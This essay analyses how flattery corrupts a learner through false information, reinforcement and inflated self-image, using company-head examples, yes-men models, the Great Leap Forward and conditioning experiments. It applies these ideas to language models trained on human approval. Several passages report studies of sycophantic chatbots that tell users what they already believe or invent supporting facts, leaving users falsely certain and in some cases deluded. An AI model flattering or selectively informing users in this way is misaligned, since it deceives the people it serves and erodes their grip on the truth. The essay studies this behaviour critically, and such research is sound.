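# How flattery corrupts a learner: false information, reinforcement and self-image in powerful people and AI systems

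## Flattery, yes-men and three ways a learner can go wrong

Flattery is praise or agreement that overstates what the speaker believes in order to please the recipient. Moralists have long thought it especially dangerous to the powerful. *Flattery* (Eylon and Heyd, 2008) quotes Montaigne: "Nothing poisons monarchs more than flattery". On the usual account, a leader surrounded by people who never object makes worse decisions over the years and eventually can no longer tell a good plan from a bad one.

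Even if that is right, it is not obvious how the damage happens. Flattery might give the leader false beliefs, reward her mistakes or inflate her view of herself, and fixing one of these might not fix the others. The distinction also matters for the newer question of whether something similar can happen to an AI system that developers train on people's approval and that may have no vanity.

### Who flatters whom

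Eylon and Heyd define flattery by its purpose as much as by its content. A flatterer praises to win favour, and they count even a true compliment as flattery if the speaker would have given a false one just as readily. They compare flattery to bribery, but with counterfeit money instead of real money, because a listener learns nothing from praise that the speaker would have offered whether or not it was true. A narrower definition, which requires the speaker to overstate, is easier to work with because one can, at least in principle, compare what people say with what they believe.

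Whether an act is ingratiation, meaning behaviour aimed at making someone like you, still depends on the motive. Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* gives the example of helping a friend study for an exam, which is ingratiation if you hope to borrow the friend's car afterwards but not if you just want to help.

Agreement can be a form of flattery, just as praise can. *Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011), a study of American chief executives, uses the term opinion conformity for statements that validate another person's opinion. It classes these as indirect flattery, since endorsing a person's view also endorses her judgement. According to JoVE, a publisher of science teaching videos, skilled conformists agree insincerely on the important issues and disagree on a few minor ones, which reduces suspicion.

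A yes-man agrees with a more powerful person regardless of the evidence. Incentives can produce yes-men even among people who aren't servile by temperament. In a 1993 economic model by Prendergast, which the blog post *Why Yes Men* summarises, employees conform because the firm rewards them for matching the boss's estimate.

Powerful people attract flattery because they have things to give. Park and colleagues describe how a well-connected chief executive can recommend a colleague for a seat on another company's board, suggest candidates when firms look for senior managers, and sway decisions about pay. People of lower standing have the most to gain from that favour, and they tend to overrate how much influence the person at the top has. Many of them compete for the attention of a few executives, so they are tempted to exaggerate to stand out. Flattery therefore goes mostly from subordinates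 to superiors. Eylon and Heyd even hold that a ruler or a boss can compliment a subordinate but cannot normally flatter one.

Vonk writes that onlookers easily spot a subordinate flattering a superior because they can see that the subordinate depends on the superior, but the superior is less suspicious. Being wary of flattery doesn't fully protect a person either. In Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, which Eylon and Heyd use as their limiting case, a conspirator flatters Caesar by telling him that Caesar hates flatterers.

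### Beliefs, policy and self-model

A learner is any person or system whose beliefs or behaviour change with experience. Here, a learner has three parts. The first is its beliefs about the world and the results of its actions. The second is its policy, a rule, learned or built in, that gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in situation s. The third is its self-model, a representation of its own abilities, character and role.

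A learner's policy can conflict with its beliefs, as when someone keeps biting their nails while wishing to stop. A self-model is also different from an ego, which is a motive to think well of oneself. A chess program that stores an estimate of its own playing strength has a minimal self-model but no ego.

Flattery can do harm through each part:

- The information channel is harm that comes from false or missing evidence about the world or about the results of one's acts.
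- The reinforcement channel is harm that comes from reward following a mistake and making it more likely, whatever the learner believes.
- The self-image channel is harm that comes from a changed view of oneself, which alters how the learner handles later evidence and choices.

Suppose the head of a company decides each quarter whether to continue a failing project. If she stops it, she can restart it the next quarter. Another quarter of work costs $10 million and has a chance, p, of producing a breakthrough worth $100 million, so continuing makes sense only if p is above 10 per cent. The true value of p is 4 per cent, so the company loses an average of $6 million each quarter she continues.

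She could have any one of three aides. Aide A falsifies the figures, which leads her to believe that p is 20 per cent. Given that belief, continuing is sensible. Her way of deciding and her opinion of herself are both sound.

Aide B tells her the true figure, 4 per cent, but applauds every decision to continue and stays silent when she stops. She knows that the project is a bad bet, but people tend to repeat what they have been rewarded for. Suppose her probability of continuing, q, starts at 30 per cent, and each round of applause closes a fifth of the gap between q and certainty, so that q becomes q + 0.2(1 − q). This rule does not depend on p, her belief about the project. After four applauded decisions to continue, q is about 71 per cent.

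Aide C also reports the true figure of 4 per cent and does not react to what she decides, but keeps telling her that she has rare judgement. She comes to read the 4 per cent as the odds for an ordinary manager. She reckons that with her in charge the odds must be three times as good, and that 12 per cent is high enough to go ahead.

Remarks like Aide C's are easy to find. One manager whom Park and colleagues interviewed recalled telling a chief executive "you've got great judgment when it comes to strategy", and noticing that he appreciated it. But real aides seldom flatter in only one way. Another manager they interviewed praised a chief executive for leading his company through a rough patch, and did not mention that industry conditions had been improving, which could have been the main reason for the recovery. In a single remark, this manager withheld evidence, rewarded the chief executive's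 past actions and praised his leadership.

### Three tests

Since flattery mixes these channels, an observer can test which one is causing the harm by changing a single thing in the learner's situation and seeing whether the harm stops.

The truth test is to tell the learner the truth about the world and about how earlier decisions turned out. With Aide A, the company head sees the 4 per cent figure and cancels the project at once. With Aide B or Aide C, the test changes nothing because she already had the true figures.

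The constant-praise test is to give the same praise whatever the learner does. If Aide B applauds stopping as warmly as continuing, the applause no longer favours either choice. The arithmetic bears this out. She continues with probability q, and applause then raises q by 0.2(1 − q). She stops with probability 1 − q, and applause then lowers q by 0.2q. The average change is

q × 0.2(1 − q) − (1 − q) × 0.2q = 0.

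When Aide B applauded only continuing, the second term was missing and the average change was always upward. Even when applause is even-handed, a particular leader may still fall into a habit by chance, and a habit she already has won't disappear just because the applause has changed. The constant-praise test therefore shows only whether she is still learning the mistake from praise. A yes-man who cheers every decision alike does less of this kind of damage than Aide B. But false figures mislead her as much as before, and Aide C's praise never depended on her decisions.

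The ownership test is to attribute the plan to someone else. If the company head continues because she thinks the project has her rare judgement behind it, she loses that reason when the plan turns out to be a rival's. Leaders do seem to regard strategies as theirs. In the survey by Park and colleagues, all but two of the chief executives who answered said they felt at least somewhat responsible for their company's current strategy, and the same number reported some sense of owning it. Park and colleagues also draw on psychological research in which people's good opinion of their own abilities extends to things they associate with those abilities. The test also has to put someone else in charge of carrying out the plan, because a leader who overrates her leadership may believe she can rescue anybody's project. Aide A's figures and Aide B's applause would still lead her to continue if the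 plan were a stranger's.

| Source of the harm | Tell her the truth about the project | Give the same praise whatever she does | Attribute the plan, and its running, to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aide A: false figures | Harm stops | Harm continues | Harm continues |
| Aide B: applause for continuing | Harm continues | Praise stops teaching the mistake | Harm continues |
| Aide C: praise of her judgement | Harm continues, unless she also learns the truth about herself | Harm continues | Harm stops or shrinks |

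The truth test needs the most care because the information and self-image channels overlap. A company head who thinks she triples a project's odds of success has a false belief about herself. Telling her the whole truth, including how ordinary her record is, might correct that belief and stop the harm from Aide C, just as it stops the harm from Aide A. It helps to run the test in two steps, first telling her the facts about the project and then the facts about herself.

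The distinction between these categories matters. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models an agreeable AI system's effect on its users as a sampling problem, in which the user sees a skewed selection of evidence. It also reports earlier findings that people rated themselves as more intelligent and more empathetic after talking with agreeable models. Someone could reach such a rating by ordinary reasoning from one-sided evidence, without vanity. It would be better evidence of ego if the company head heard the whole truth, understood it and still found reasons to discount it.

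The company head may take Aide B's applause as a sign that Aide B knows something good about the project, in which case it misleads her as false figures would. Telling her that Aide B claps for every continuation should prevent that inference, but she may still enjoy the applause. Park and colleagues cite evidence that flattery can have some influence even on people who suspect it is insincere. One reason, Eylon and Heyd suggest, is that a person can enjoy being thought worth flattering.

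### How a language model learns

To ask the same questions about an AI system, we need to know when it learns and when it does not. A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Numbers inside the network, called weights, determine those probabilities. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the network predicts each next piece of an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, they adjust the weights slightly to make the pieces that actually came next more probable. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay for general readers, compares this broad kind of training to rewiring a digital brain by trial and error, strengthening some connections and weakening others.

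A pretrained network continues text but is not yet a good assistant, so developers refine it in a stage called post-training. Improvements in AI increasingly depend on this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers commonly start by training the network to imitate example answers. Then they use signals of approval, such as ratings, preferences or a user's thumbs-up. Typically, a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the language model's weights to make answers with high predicted approval more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Claude's new constitution*, an announcement by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, lists rankings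 of possible responses among the material that can be used to train later versions.

Training on human approval can go wrong because people sometimes approve of the wrong answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that if people tend to prefer answers that agree with what a user already thinks, the reward model can learn a rule of thumb that agreement is good, and training the language model with that reward model can make it more agreeable still. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or praise its user at the expense of accuracy. Researchers dispute how much of it comes from human approval. Yang and Zehr (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that it was typically well established in three open models before preference training began.

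In sycophancy, the AI system is the flatterer. When the AI system is the learner being corrupted, its position is like the company head's, and the people who rate its answers are like the aides. A rater who approves a mistaken answer is usually not trying to please the system, so the approval is not flattery in the strict sense. It still does the same harm through reinforcement, because that harm depends only on a mistake being rewarded.

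After training, developers usually release the model with its weights fixed. From then on, the context varies. This is the text the model works from, including instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or saved notes. It affects the output without changing the weights. Applause may change a person slightly from one day to the next, but a language model in ordinary use keeps the same weights. If a user types that an answer was brilliant, those words enter the context and may affect the rest of that conversation. If the user clicks a thumbs-up instead, the conversation may continue unchanged, but the developer can use the click in a later round of training, which does affect the weights. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character it intends Claude to have, note that Claude can lack lasting memory and can run as many copies at once,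 so praise in one conversation need not reach any of the others.

The three parts of a learner apply to language models, though some more clearly than others, and none of them requires an ego. A language model literally has a policy, since it assigns a probability to every possible continuation of its context. It also has a lot of information about the world in its weights and its context, and either can be wrong. There is some reason to think it has a self-model too. Askell and Carlsmith write that training Claude in even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its understanding of who it is. Their example is a rule to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, from which Claude might generalise that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

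In *The importance of AI character*, the research group Forethought expects AI systems to advise political leaders and run whole organisations. The worry about power-induced drift is that gaining or holding such power would make an AI system behave worse, as people often say happens to flattered rulers. This would be hard to check in advance because, as *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* argues using King Lear and his daughters, people's good behaviour while they have no power over you is a poor guide to what they will do once they have it.

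## False information: how agreement misleads even a careful leader

Aide A misled the company head by falsifying figures, and hiring somebody honest could fix that. But the way a boss pays ordinary employees can be enough to make them mislead her, even if she wants only the truth.

### Yes-men without vanity

Prendergast (1993) explained why in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*. A boss needs to estimate some number X, say next year's sales of a new product. She asks a worker to research it, and he gets an estimate S. The harder he works, the closer S tends to be to X. The boss also has her own estimate, B, which is rougher than his.

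*Why Yes Men* assumes that nobody will ever learn more about X than these two estimates, so the boss can't wait and pay the worker by results. Instead, she can compare his figure with hers. If both are estimating the same truth, their figures should be fairly close, and a careless guess will usually be further from hers. So she pays him more the closer his report comes to B.

This works as long as the worker has no idea what B is. Her estimate scatters around the truth, so his best guess at B is the same as his best guess at X, and he does best by reporting it honestly.

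The trouble starts when he picks up a hint of what she thinks. Suppose his research points to sales of 100, and her remark in a meeting suggests that she expects about 80. His research has an error variance (the average squared error) of 1, her estimate has one of 4, and his reading of her opinion has one of 5. Neither of them knew anything about sales, X, beforehand. As a clue to X, the hint has a variance of 4 + 5 = 9, against 1 for his research, so it should get a tenth of the weight, and his best estimate of sales is 98. But his pay depends on her estimate, B. As a clue to B, his research has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, the same as the hint, so the two should get equal weight. His best guess at B is therefore 90, and he reports that instead of 98.

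A clever boss might try to undo this. She knows that he splits the difference between his research and her opinion, so she can double his report and subtract her own estimate, which gives 100 if her estimate really is 80. But she doesn't know how he read her remark, and any misreading ends up in her answer. Her reconstruction of his research has an error variance of 6, compared with 1 for an honest report. So although she isn't fooled, she still loses most of the value of his research.

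In Prendergast's model, the boss has no wish to hear that she is right and the worker doesn't care whether she likes him, but he may still spend his time finding out what she thinks when he should be studying the market. Prendergast concludes that a firm can do better by giving up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest, and that the pull towards conformity is likely to make firms centralise decisions more than they otherwise would.

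*Dysmemic Pressure* (2025), a paper on how organisations handle information, concludes that the yes-man "is not a character flaw" and blames the structure of subjective evaluation itself. The paper goes too far in blaming the structure. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) replied to Prendergast that a firm with the right contract can get both hard work and truthful reports. If so, a boss who has to judge her staff subjectively can avoid yes-men, though she may not be able to under the contracts firms actually use.

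The model also fits real offices imperfectly. *Why Yes Men* points out that the boss in Prendergast's model should hide her opinion until the worker has reported, whereas real bosses with yes-men tend to make their opinions known. Perhaps they want to show dominance, a motive close to vanity. Or perhaps their own bosses judge them partly by whether their staff agree with them, which involves no vanity but extends the problem up the hierarchy. The model shows that yes-men can appear without vanity, but not that vanity plays no part in producing them.

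People can agree for reasons other than pay. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a company whose AI assistant is less accurate on the user's topic than the company advertises. The company gains nothing from agreement itself and only wants the assistant to look as accurate as advertised. A source with good evidence relies less on what everyone already believed, so it gives bolder answers. A weaker source can imitate it by exaggerating, and this is the best policy when users check every answer at the same rate. But if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often, the best policy is to pull some answers back towards what the user already thought, because unsurprising answers attract fewer checks and checks hurt a weak source on average.

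The result assumes that the company commits to its reporting policy in advance and that users know the policy. Subordinates make no such formal commitment. But a boss who asks to see the reasoning behind a report only when it surprises her gives her weaker staff a reason to tell her what she already expects.

Subordinates sometimes keep quiet for the boss's own sake. Garicano and Rayo (2015), in *Why organizations fail*, model an employee who conceals compromising information to protect his boss from the consequences of knowing it. The boss ends up as ignorant as if the employee had been trying to please her.

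### What three endorsements are worth

A boss who understands all this can allow for it. How much she recovers depends on what she knows about her advisers.

Suppose a project is as likely to be sound as not, so the leader's prior, the probability she gives it before asking anyone, is 0.5. An honest adviser calls it sound with probability 0.8 if it is sound and 0.3 if it isn't. A yes-man, who has noticed that she likes the project, always calls it sound. She asks three advisers, who form their views separately, and all three call it sound.

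If she knows that they are honest, the chance of three endorsements is 0.8³ = 0.512 for a sound project and 0.3³ = 0.027 for an unsound one. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

0.512 / (0.512 + 0.027) ≈ 0.95.

If she knows that all three are yes-men, they would have endorsed the project whatever its quality. She stays at 0.5.

More often she won't know which advisers are yes-men. Suppose each is a yes-man with probability 0.5, independently of the others. Each adviser then endorses a sound project with probability 0.9 and an unsound one with probability 0.65. All three endorse a sound project with probability 0.729 and an unsound one with probability about 0.275, so if all three endorse a project, she should believe that it is sound with probability 0.73.

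Now suppose that either all three are yes-men or none is, with equal chance. This could happen if they have all heard the same rumour that she punishes dissent. The chance of three endorsements is then (1 + 0.512)/2 = 0.756 for a sound project and (1 + 0.027)/2 ≈ 0.514 for an unsound one, so her probability that the project is sound is only about 0.60. Each adviser is as likely to be honest as before, but there is now an even chance that none of them is. Their unanimity also raises the probability that they are all yes-men from 50 per cent to 79 per cent.

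An objection works differently, because a yes-man never makes one:

| What she knows about the advisers | Probability the project is sound after three endorsements | After two endorsements and one objection |
|---|---|---|
| All are honest | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| All are yes-men | 0.50 | Cannot happen |
| Each is a yes-man with probability 0.5, independently | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| All are yes-men or none is, with equal chance | 0.60 | 0.67 |

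When yes-men are scattered among the advisers, a single objection outweighs two endorsements, because only the endorsements could have come from yes-men. In the bottom row, one objection proves that the whole group is honest, so she can give the other two opinions full weight. She should therefore be more confident in the project after two endorsements and one objection than after three endorsements.

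None of these leaders makes a mistake. Flattery that a leader recognises deprives her of information but doesn't push her beliefs in the wrong direction. It does more harm when she believes her yes-men are honest advisers, because her confidence then reaches 0.95 on evidence that justifies 0.5.

Suppose a sound project earns $1 million and an unsound one loses $3 million, so that she should go ahead only if the probability that the project is sound is above 0.75. With three honest advisers, she goes ahead when they all agree, and makes about $216,000 on average for each project she considers. With three advisers she knows are yes-men, her estimate stays at 0.5, so she turns the project down and makes nothing. With three yes-men she believes are honest, she goes ahead every time and loses $1 million on average. If the stakes made the project worth accepting at 0.5, she would go ahead in both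 of the last two cases, with the same average result.

Recognising the flattery also gives a leader a reason to seek better evidence. If she puts the probability at 0.5, she knows that she is ignorant and can run a trial or ask an outsider, but at 0.95 she sees little reason to do either. The same arithmetic applies to a leader who takes compliments as evidence of her own ability, and to an AI system that receives false reports.

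### Misleading someone with true examples

A yes-man can mislead his boss without saying anything false, by telling her only the facts that support her opinion and letting her draw the conclusion. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths analyse how this affects a person who reasons perfectly well.

Their example is a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Somebody shows you the numbers 2-4-6 and asks what rule they follow. You guess "even numbers going up by two". The real rule is just "three even numbers". A helpful assistant then offers 8-10-12 as another example.

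How much you should learn from 8-10-12 depends on how the assistant chose it. There are 125,000 ways to pick three even numbers up to 100 in order, if repeats count, and only 48 of these go up by two each time. If the assistant had drawn an example at random, 8-10-12 would be about 2,600 times as likely under your rule as under the real one, and you would be right to feel nearly certain. But if the assistant picked an example to fit your guess, it would have offered something like 8-10-12 under either rule, and you have learned nothing. Your reasoning is fine in both cases, but you are mistaken about where the example came from.

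Batista and Griffiths prove a more general version. Suppose many people each choose a hypothesis at random, with the probability that the first evidence gives it, and an assistant then shows each person examples drawn from the hypothesis they chose. After they update, the average probability they give to each hypothesis is unchanged, so as a group they are no closer to the truth. Yet anyone who keeps receiving examples of the same hypothesis becomes more and more certain of it. If the examples came from the real rule instead, everyone would converge on it, provided it was among the hypotheses they were considering.

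The researchers recruited 557 people online to play the game with an AI model, GPT-5.1. In each of three rounds, participants saw three numbers, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. Everyone started with 2-4-6. For the later rounds, the researchers assigned each person to one of five assistants with different instructions. One chose examples that fitted the person's guess, another chose examples that contradicted it, and a third went through a fixed list of random even numbers. The fourth had no special instructions about its examples. The fifth was told to validate people's thinking enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent.

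Among those who saw random examples, 29.5 per cent found the rule, compared with 14.1 per cent with contradicting examples, 8.4 per cent with confirming ones and 5.9 per cent with the ordinary, uninstructed assistant. Average confidence rose in the two groups least likely to find the rule, by 9.5 points with confirming examples and 5.4 points with the ordinary assistant. It fell by 20.6 points with contradicting examples and 56.8 points with random ones.

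The confidence results are stronger than the discovery results. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting examples could be due to chance, and the researchers had not planned in advance to compare random examples with the ordinary assistant. In the random group, 16 per cent of people dropped out before giving a final rating, compared with 2 per cent in the confirming group. Even with unbiased, random examples, about seven in ten people missed the rule.

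Only the fifth assistant flattered people outright. Of the people who used it, 11.8 per cent found the rule, about twice the share with the ordinary assistant. The study doesn't report a statistical test of that gap, so it is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that warm words did more harm than the choice of examples.

The theory applies to a leader only if she believes that her advisers chose their examples without regard to her opinion. Many leaders probably do. But the experiment took about five minutes, and nobody had anything at stake. Batista and Griffiths leave open whether the effect would be weaker or stronger for deeply held beliefs.

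### When the leader suspects flattery

A careful leader would notice that her advisers always agree with her, but the puzzle leaves this out. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) include it in a simulation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They built the simulation to explain why some people come to hold outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots, and suggest it may also help explain why powerful people surrounded by yes-men seem detached from reality.

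In the simulation, a user wants to know which of two claims is true and starts out thinking them equally likely. In each round, she says which claim she believes, picking each with the probability she currently gives it. The chatbot then looks at two new facts. Each fact points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it otherwise, so a single fact is weak evidence. An impartial chatbot picks one of the two at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she just stated, inventing it if necessary. The user then updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule.

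Chandra and colleagues varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic, from never to always in steps of 10 per cent, and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each step. They counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the false claim. A user who believed the chatbot was impartial almost never became that sure when it was impartial, but did so half the time when it was always sycophantic. In the always-sycophantic conversations, the chatbot's replies contained no information about the world, and the user's first opinion tended to determine her final one. Even 10 per cent sycophancy raised the rate measurably.

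They also ran a chatbot that invented facts at random, ignoring the user's opinion. It did less damage than the sycophantic one at every level. Inventions that follow the user's opinion do more damage because they reinforce it. When she leans one way, the chatbot supports her, so she leans further and is more likely to say the same thing next time, which brings more support. Restricting the sycophantic chatbot to true facts helped, but it still raised the rate of false certainty by choosing the more agreeable of two facts.

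Next they made the user suspicious. She knew how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but had to estimate how often it did so during the conversation. False certainty became much rarer, but it was still more common than with an impartial chatbot when the rate of sycophancy was between 10 and 50 per cent. Above that it declined, because constant agreement revealed the sycophancy. For a suspicious user, the chatbot that told only the truth was more dangerous than the one that lied, probably because selective truths are harder to detect. This fits the advice JoVE reports, that a skilled conformist should occasionally disagree on something minor.

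The paper's title makes the result for suspicious users sound more alarming than it is. There is a limit to how often evidence can mislead someone who reasons correctly from a correct picture of her source. To go from even odds to 99 per cent sure of a falsehood, she must see evidence that is 99 times as probable if the falsehood is true as if it is not, and such misleading evidence can turn up at most one time in 99. The suspicious user has a correct picture of the chatbot except for its rate of sycophancy, so the limit applies to her average risk across the rates she thinks possible. Her risk can be higher at some rates, but the average is at most about 1 per cent. The user who becomes certain of a falsehood half the time calculates correctly but has a badly wrong idea of the chatbot.

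Chandra and colleagues reply that a small risk matters when a billion people use chatbots. It matters less for a single company head, who can also check what she is told, for instance by visiting the factory, while the simulated user learns about the world only through the chatbot. But she is worse off in some ways, since nobody tells her how her advisers choose their words or how much weight each fact deserves.

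Real people may not use their suspicions as well as the simulated user does. Chandra and colleagues describe two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose conversations with chatbots led them into delusions. Both came to suspect that the chatbot might be sycophantic but kept believing what it told them. This is hard to explain by false information alone, so the agreement may also have been affecting them in some other way.

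### Grain that did not exist

China's Great Leap Forward is probably the best-known case of leaders receiving false reports from across a whole country. Mao Zedong launched the campaign in 1958 to industrialise China quickly, and it pushed the peasants into vast communes. Local officials competed to announce record harvests. The government put the 1958 grain harvest at 375 million tonnes, but historians now put it at about 200 million.

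The state based its demands for grain on the reported harvest, so villages that had exaggerated their harvests had to hand over grain they needed to eat. Leaders who believed there was a huge surplus saw no danger in cutting the area sown with grain by about a tenth in 1959, or in exporting millions of tonnes. Estimates of deaths in the famine that followed range from about 15 million to 45 million.

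An official was in a similar position to Prendergast's worker, but a harsher one. His superiors had no good independent measure of the harvest. They expected communes to produce far more than family farms, and they judged him partly by whether his figures matched that expectation. He could lose more than a bonus by reporting a low figure, since his superiors might treat it as disloyalty.

In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, James Kung and Shuo Chen (2011) compared provinces to look for the effect of career incentives. Some provincial leaders were full members of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Others were alternate members, who could attend its meetings but not vote, and who would gain much more status and privilege if promoted. Excessive grain collection was about 3 per cent higher in provinces under alternate members, and Kung and Chen attribute about 17 per cent of the excess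 death rate to this difference in rank. They take this as evidence that career incentives mattered more than ideology or personal temperament. But they measured grain collection, not false reporting, and an ambitious official might have taken too much grain without deceiving anyone.

In the autumn of 1958, better information might have helped a great deal to prevent the famine, because the plans for sowing and exports rested on a surplus that did not exist. But it would have had to come from a source the leadership already trusted. Early in 1959, when collectors could not find the grain, Mao endorsed a report from Guangdong province that villages were hiding it. Someone wrongly sure of a bumper harvest could reasonably conclude from an honest report of an empty barn that the villagers had stolen the grain, so more reports from the same villages would not have corrected the mistake. Officials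 from outside the province might have corrected it by weighing the grain themselves.

By that summer, ignorance is a less convincing explanation. At a party meeting at Lushan in July 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a private letter criticising the campaign and the exaggerated claims behind it. Before leaving Lushan, the leaders cut the official figure for the 1958 harvest to 250 million tonnes and condemned Peng. Mao dismissed Peng and began purging others who shared his doubts. The state then took about 40 per cent of the 1959 harvest, up from about a quarter in 1957.

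Lushan comes close to the truth test, and the harm continued, but the test was not clean. The new figure was still a quarter too high, and Mao may sincerely have thought that Peng was exaggerating the problems to weaken him. If so, Mao still lacked information he could trust. He may equally have understood the situation well enough and put his authority first, in which case better statistics would not have changed the policy. The purge also made the next year's information worse, because officials across China could now see that the defence minister had lost his post for reporting honestly.

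We can't tell from a single disaster how much false reports are to blame. Garicano and Rayo warn that hindsight makes failures look predictable and that people pick the cases that suit their theories, and they treat their own examples as "parables rather than as direct evidence of causal links". The same caution applies to the Great Leap Forward. The information was always available at least in the villages, where the people who had inflated the harvest figures knew how much grain there was, and many of them kept collecting it.

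## Reinforcement: how applause can strengthen a known mistake

An official who knew that the barns were empty had nothing to learn from better statistics. If he kept collecting grain anyway, he may have worked out that collecting was good for his career and refusing was dangerous. Reward can also keep a mistake going without any such calculation, because rewarded behavior can become a habit.

In reinforcement, an act becomes more or less likely because of what followed it on earlier occasions. Persuasion also changes what people do, but by changing what they believe. Aide B's applause did not change the company head's beliefs. If Aide B had told her that the market was about to turn, and she had continued the project for that reason, that would have been persuasion.

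Applause can also work as a temptation. The company head may know that continuing the project brings applause, and deliberately continue at the shareholders' expense to get more of it. She is then following a plan rather than a habit. Neither the truth test nor the constant-praise test can distinguish the two, because learning the facts about the project would fix neither, and applauding both choices removes the reward for preferring one. Telling her that Aide B is leaving tomorrow, which will end the applause, would help distinguish them. A leader who was continuing for the applause would then have no reason to go on, while one with a habit would probably continue next quarter as well.

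### Ten rounds of applause

When Aide B first appeared, each round of applause made the company head more likely to continue the project, and its losses had no effect on her. People do learn from losses, so a fairer example includes their effect too.

Suppose she carries a score, Q, for continuing. It is a running record of how continuing has felt, not her estimate of what the project is worth. Each time she continues, the score changes by the rule

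Q ← Q + 0.2(r − Q),

where r is the reward she has just received. The score moves a fifth of the way from its old value towards the latest reward. It starts at 0. Continuing truly pays −1 and stopping pays 0. Applause adds 1.5 to continuing, so r is 0.5 with applause and −1 without it.

Suppose she continues ten times in a row, with or without applause. With applause, her score rises to 0.10, then 0.18, and reaches about 0.45 after the tenth round. Without it, her score falls to −0.20, then −0.36, and ends at about −0.89.

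A formula called softmax turns the scores into a choice. It favours the option with the higher score but leaves some room for chance, and a number called the temperature sets how much. With the score for stopping at 0 and a temperature of 0.25, her probability of continuing is

1 / (1 + e^(−Q/0.25)).

This starts at 50 per cent. After ten rounds it is about 86 per cent with applause and 3 per cent without. She knew the true figures throughout, but the rule does not include them.

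| Applause | Score for continuing | Score for stopping | Chance of continuing next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.89 | 0 | 3% |
| Worth 0.8, for continuing only | −0.18 | 0 | 33% |
| Worth 1.5, for continuing only | 0.45 | 0 | 86% |
| Worth 1.5, for either choice, after ten rounds of each | 0.45 | 1.34 | 3% |

Applause makes a mistake much more common even when the applause is worth less than the loss the mistake causes. Equal applause for the mistake and the alternative does no harm once the learner has tried both, because the difference between their scores then comes entirely from the losses.

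The example's weak point is that the company head decides entirely by habit, whereas real people also think. Suppose she uses a weighted average of her score for continuing and the true value, −1, which she knows. With equal weights, her chance of continuing after ten applauded rounds is about 25 per cent, compared with 2 per cent if nobody had applauded. Habit must carry about 70 per cent of the weight for her to be more likely to continue than to stop. The effect on real leaders therefore depends partly on how much of what they do comes from habit, which can't be calculated from this example.

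How quickly the habit fades also depends on who feels the loss. If Aide B stops clapping and the company head still feels each loss in full, her chance of continuing falls from 86 to about 11 per cent after she continues for five more rounds. But a powerful person's losses often fall on other people or arrive years later. If she feels neither reward nor loss once the applause stops, her chance of continuing is still about 64 per cent after the same five rounds. The rule doesn't require vanity, and developers who train AI systems on approval also make rewarded behaviour more likely.

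### Agreement in student rooms

It is harder to show that praise does this to adults than to state the rule. The classic attempt is Verplanck's *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation* (1955). He had 17 students from a Harvard course on learning hold seemingly ordinary conversations with 24 people, mostly their friends and roommates, about holidays, Marxism, architecture and the pianist Liberace. Each student secretly counted the other person's statements, often with marks in the margin of a book, and recorded those that began with "I think", "I believe" or something similar as opinions.

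Each conversation had three ten-minute periods. For 17 of the speakers, the student barely reacted in the first period. In the second, the student rewarded every opinion by agreeing with it or paraphrasing it. In the third, the student disagreed with every opinion or fell silent. The median share of statements that were opinions rose from 32 per cent in the first period to 56 per cent in the second, then fell to 33 per cent in the third.

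To check whether people simply become more opinionated as a conversation warms up, Verplanck gave the other seven speakers agreement first, then silence, then agreement again. Their median shares of opinions were 57, 30 and 60 per cent. All 24 speakers offered a larger share of opinions when rewarded than in the unrewarded period before. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all 24 being increases would have been about one in 17 million. The speakers didn't talk noticeably faster or slower.

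Even taken at face value, this experiment differs from Aide B's case in two ways. The students agreed with every opinion, so they gave the speaker no reason to prefer one to another. Such a yes-man might make a leader more opinionated without making her opinions any worse. Verplanck's speakers also lost nothing by stating an opinion, whereas the company head loses money every time she continues.

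The records are open to doubt. The students who counted the opinions also gave the rewards, and they knew what result to expect. Only one of them used a tape recorder. Verplanck rejected "without hesitation" the idea that they had made up their data, and he doubted that their expectations had much affected what they counted as an opinion. He suggested repeating the experiment with recordings.

Azrin, Holz, Ulrich and colleagues (1961) tried to repeat it and published the results under nearly the same title, *The Control of the Content of Conversation through Reinforcement*. Only two of their 19 student experimenters managed to follow the procedure, and there was evidence that some of the others had invented part or all of their data. Four experienced experimenters then tried, and none could finish. When the experimenters gave no reaction, all twelve speakers walked out within ten minutes.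 Ulrich tried again in *Conversation Control* (1962), with 151 students. About one in five followed the procedure to the end, and their records showed no significant effect.

This doesn't prove that Verplanck's students invented anything. They had practised conditioning on rats and people beforehand, and they could ask a neutral question such as "What did you say?" when a speaker began to slow down. Three more students in the course had told him that they couldn't do the experiment. Still, all 17 who attempted it succeeded, and all 24 speakers changed in the predicted direction, which is suspiciously clean for a procedure that most later students couldn't carry out.

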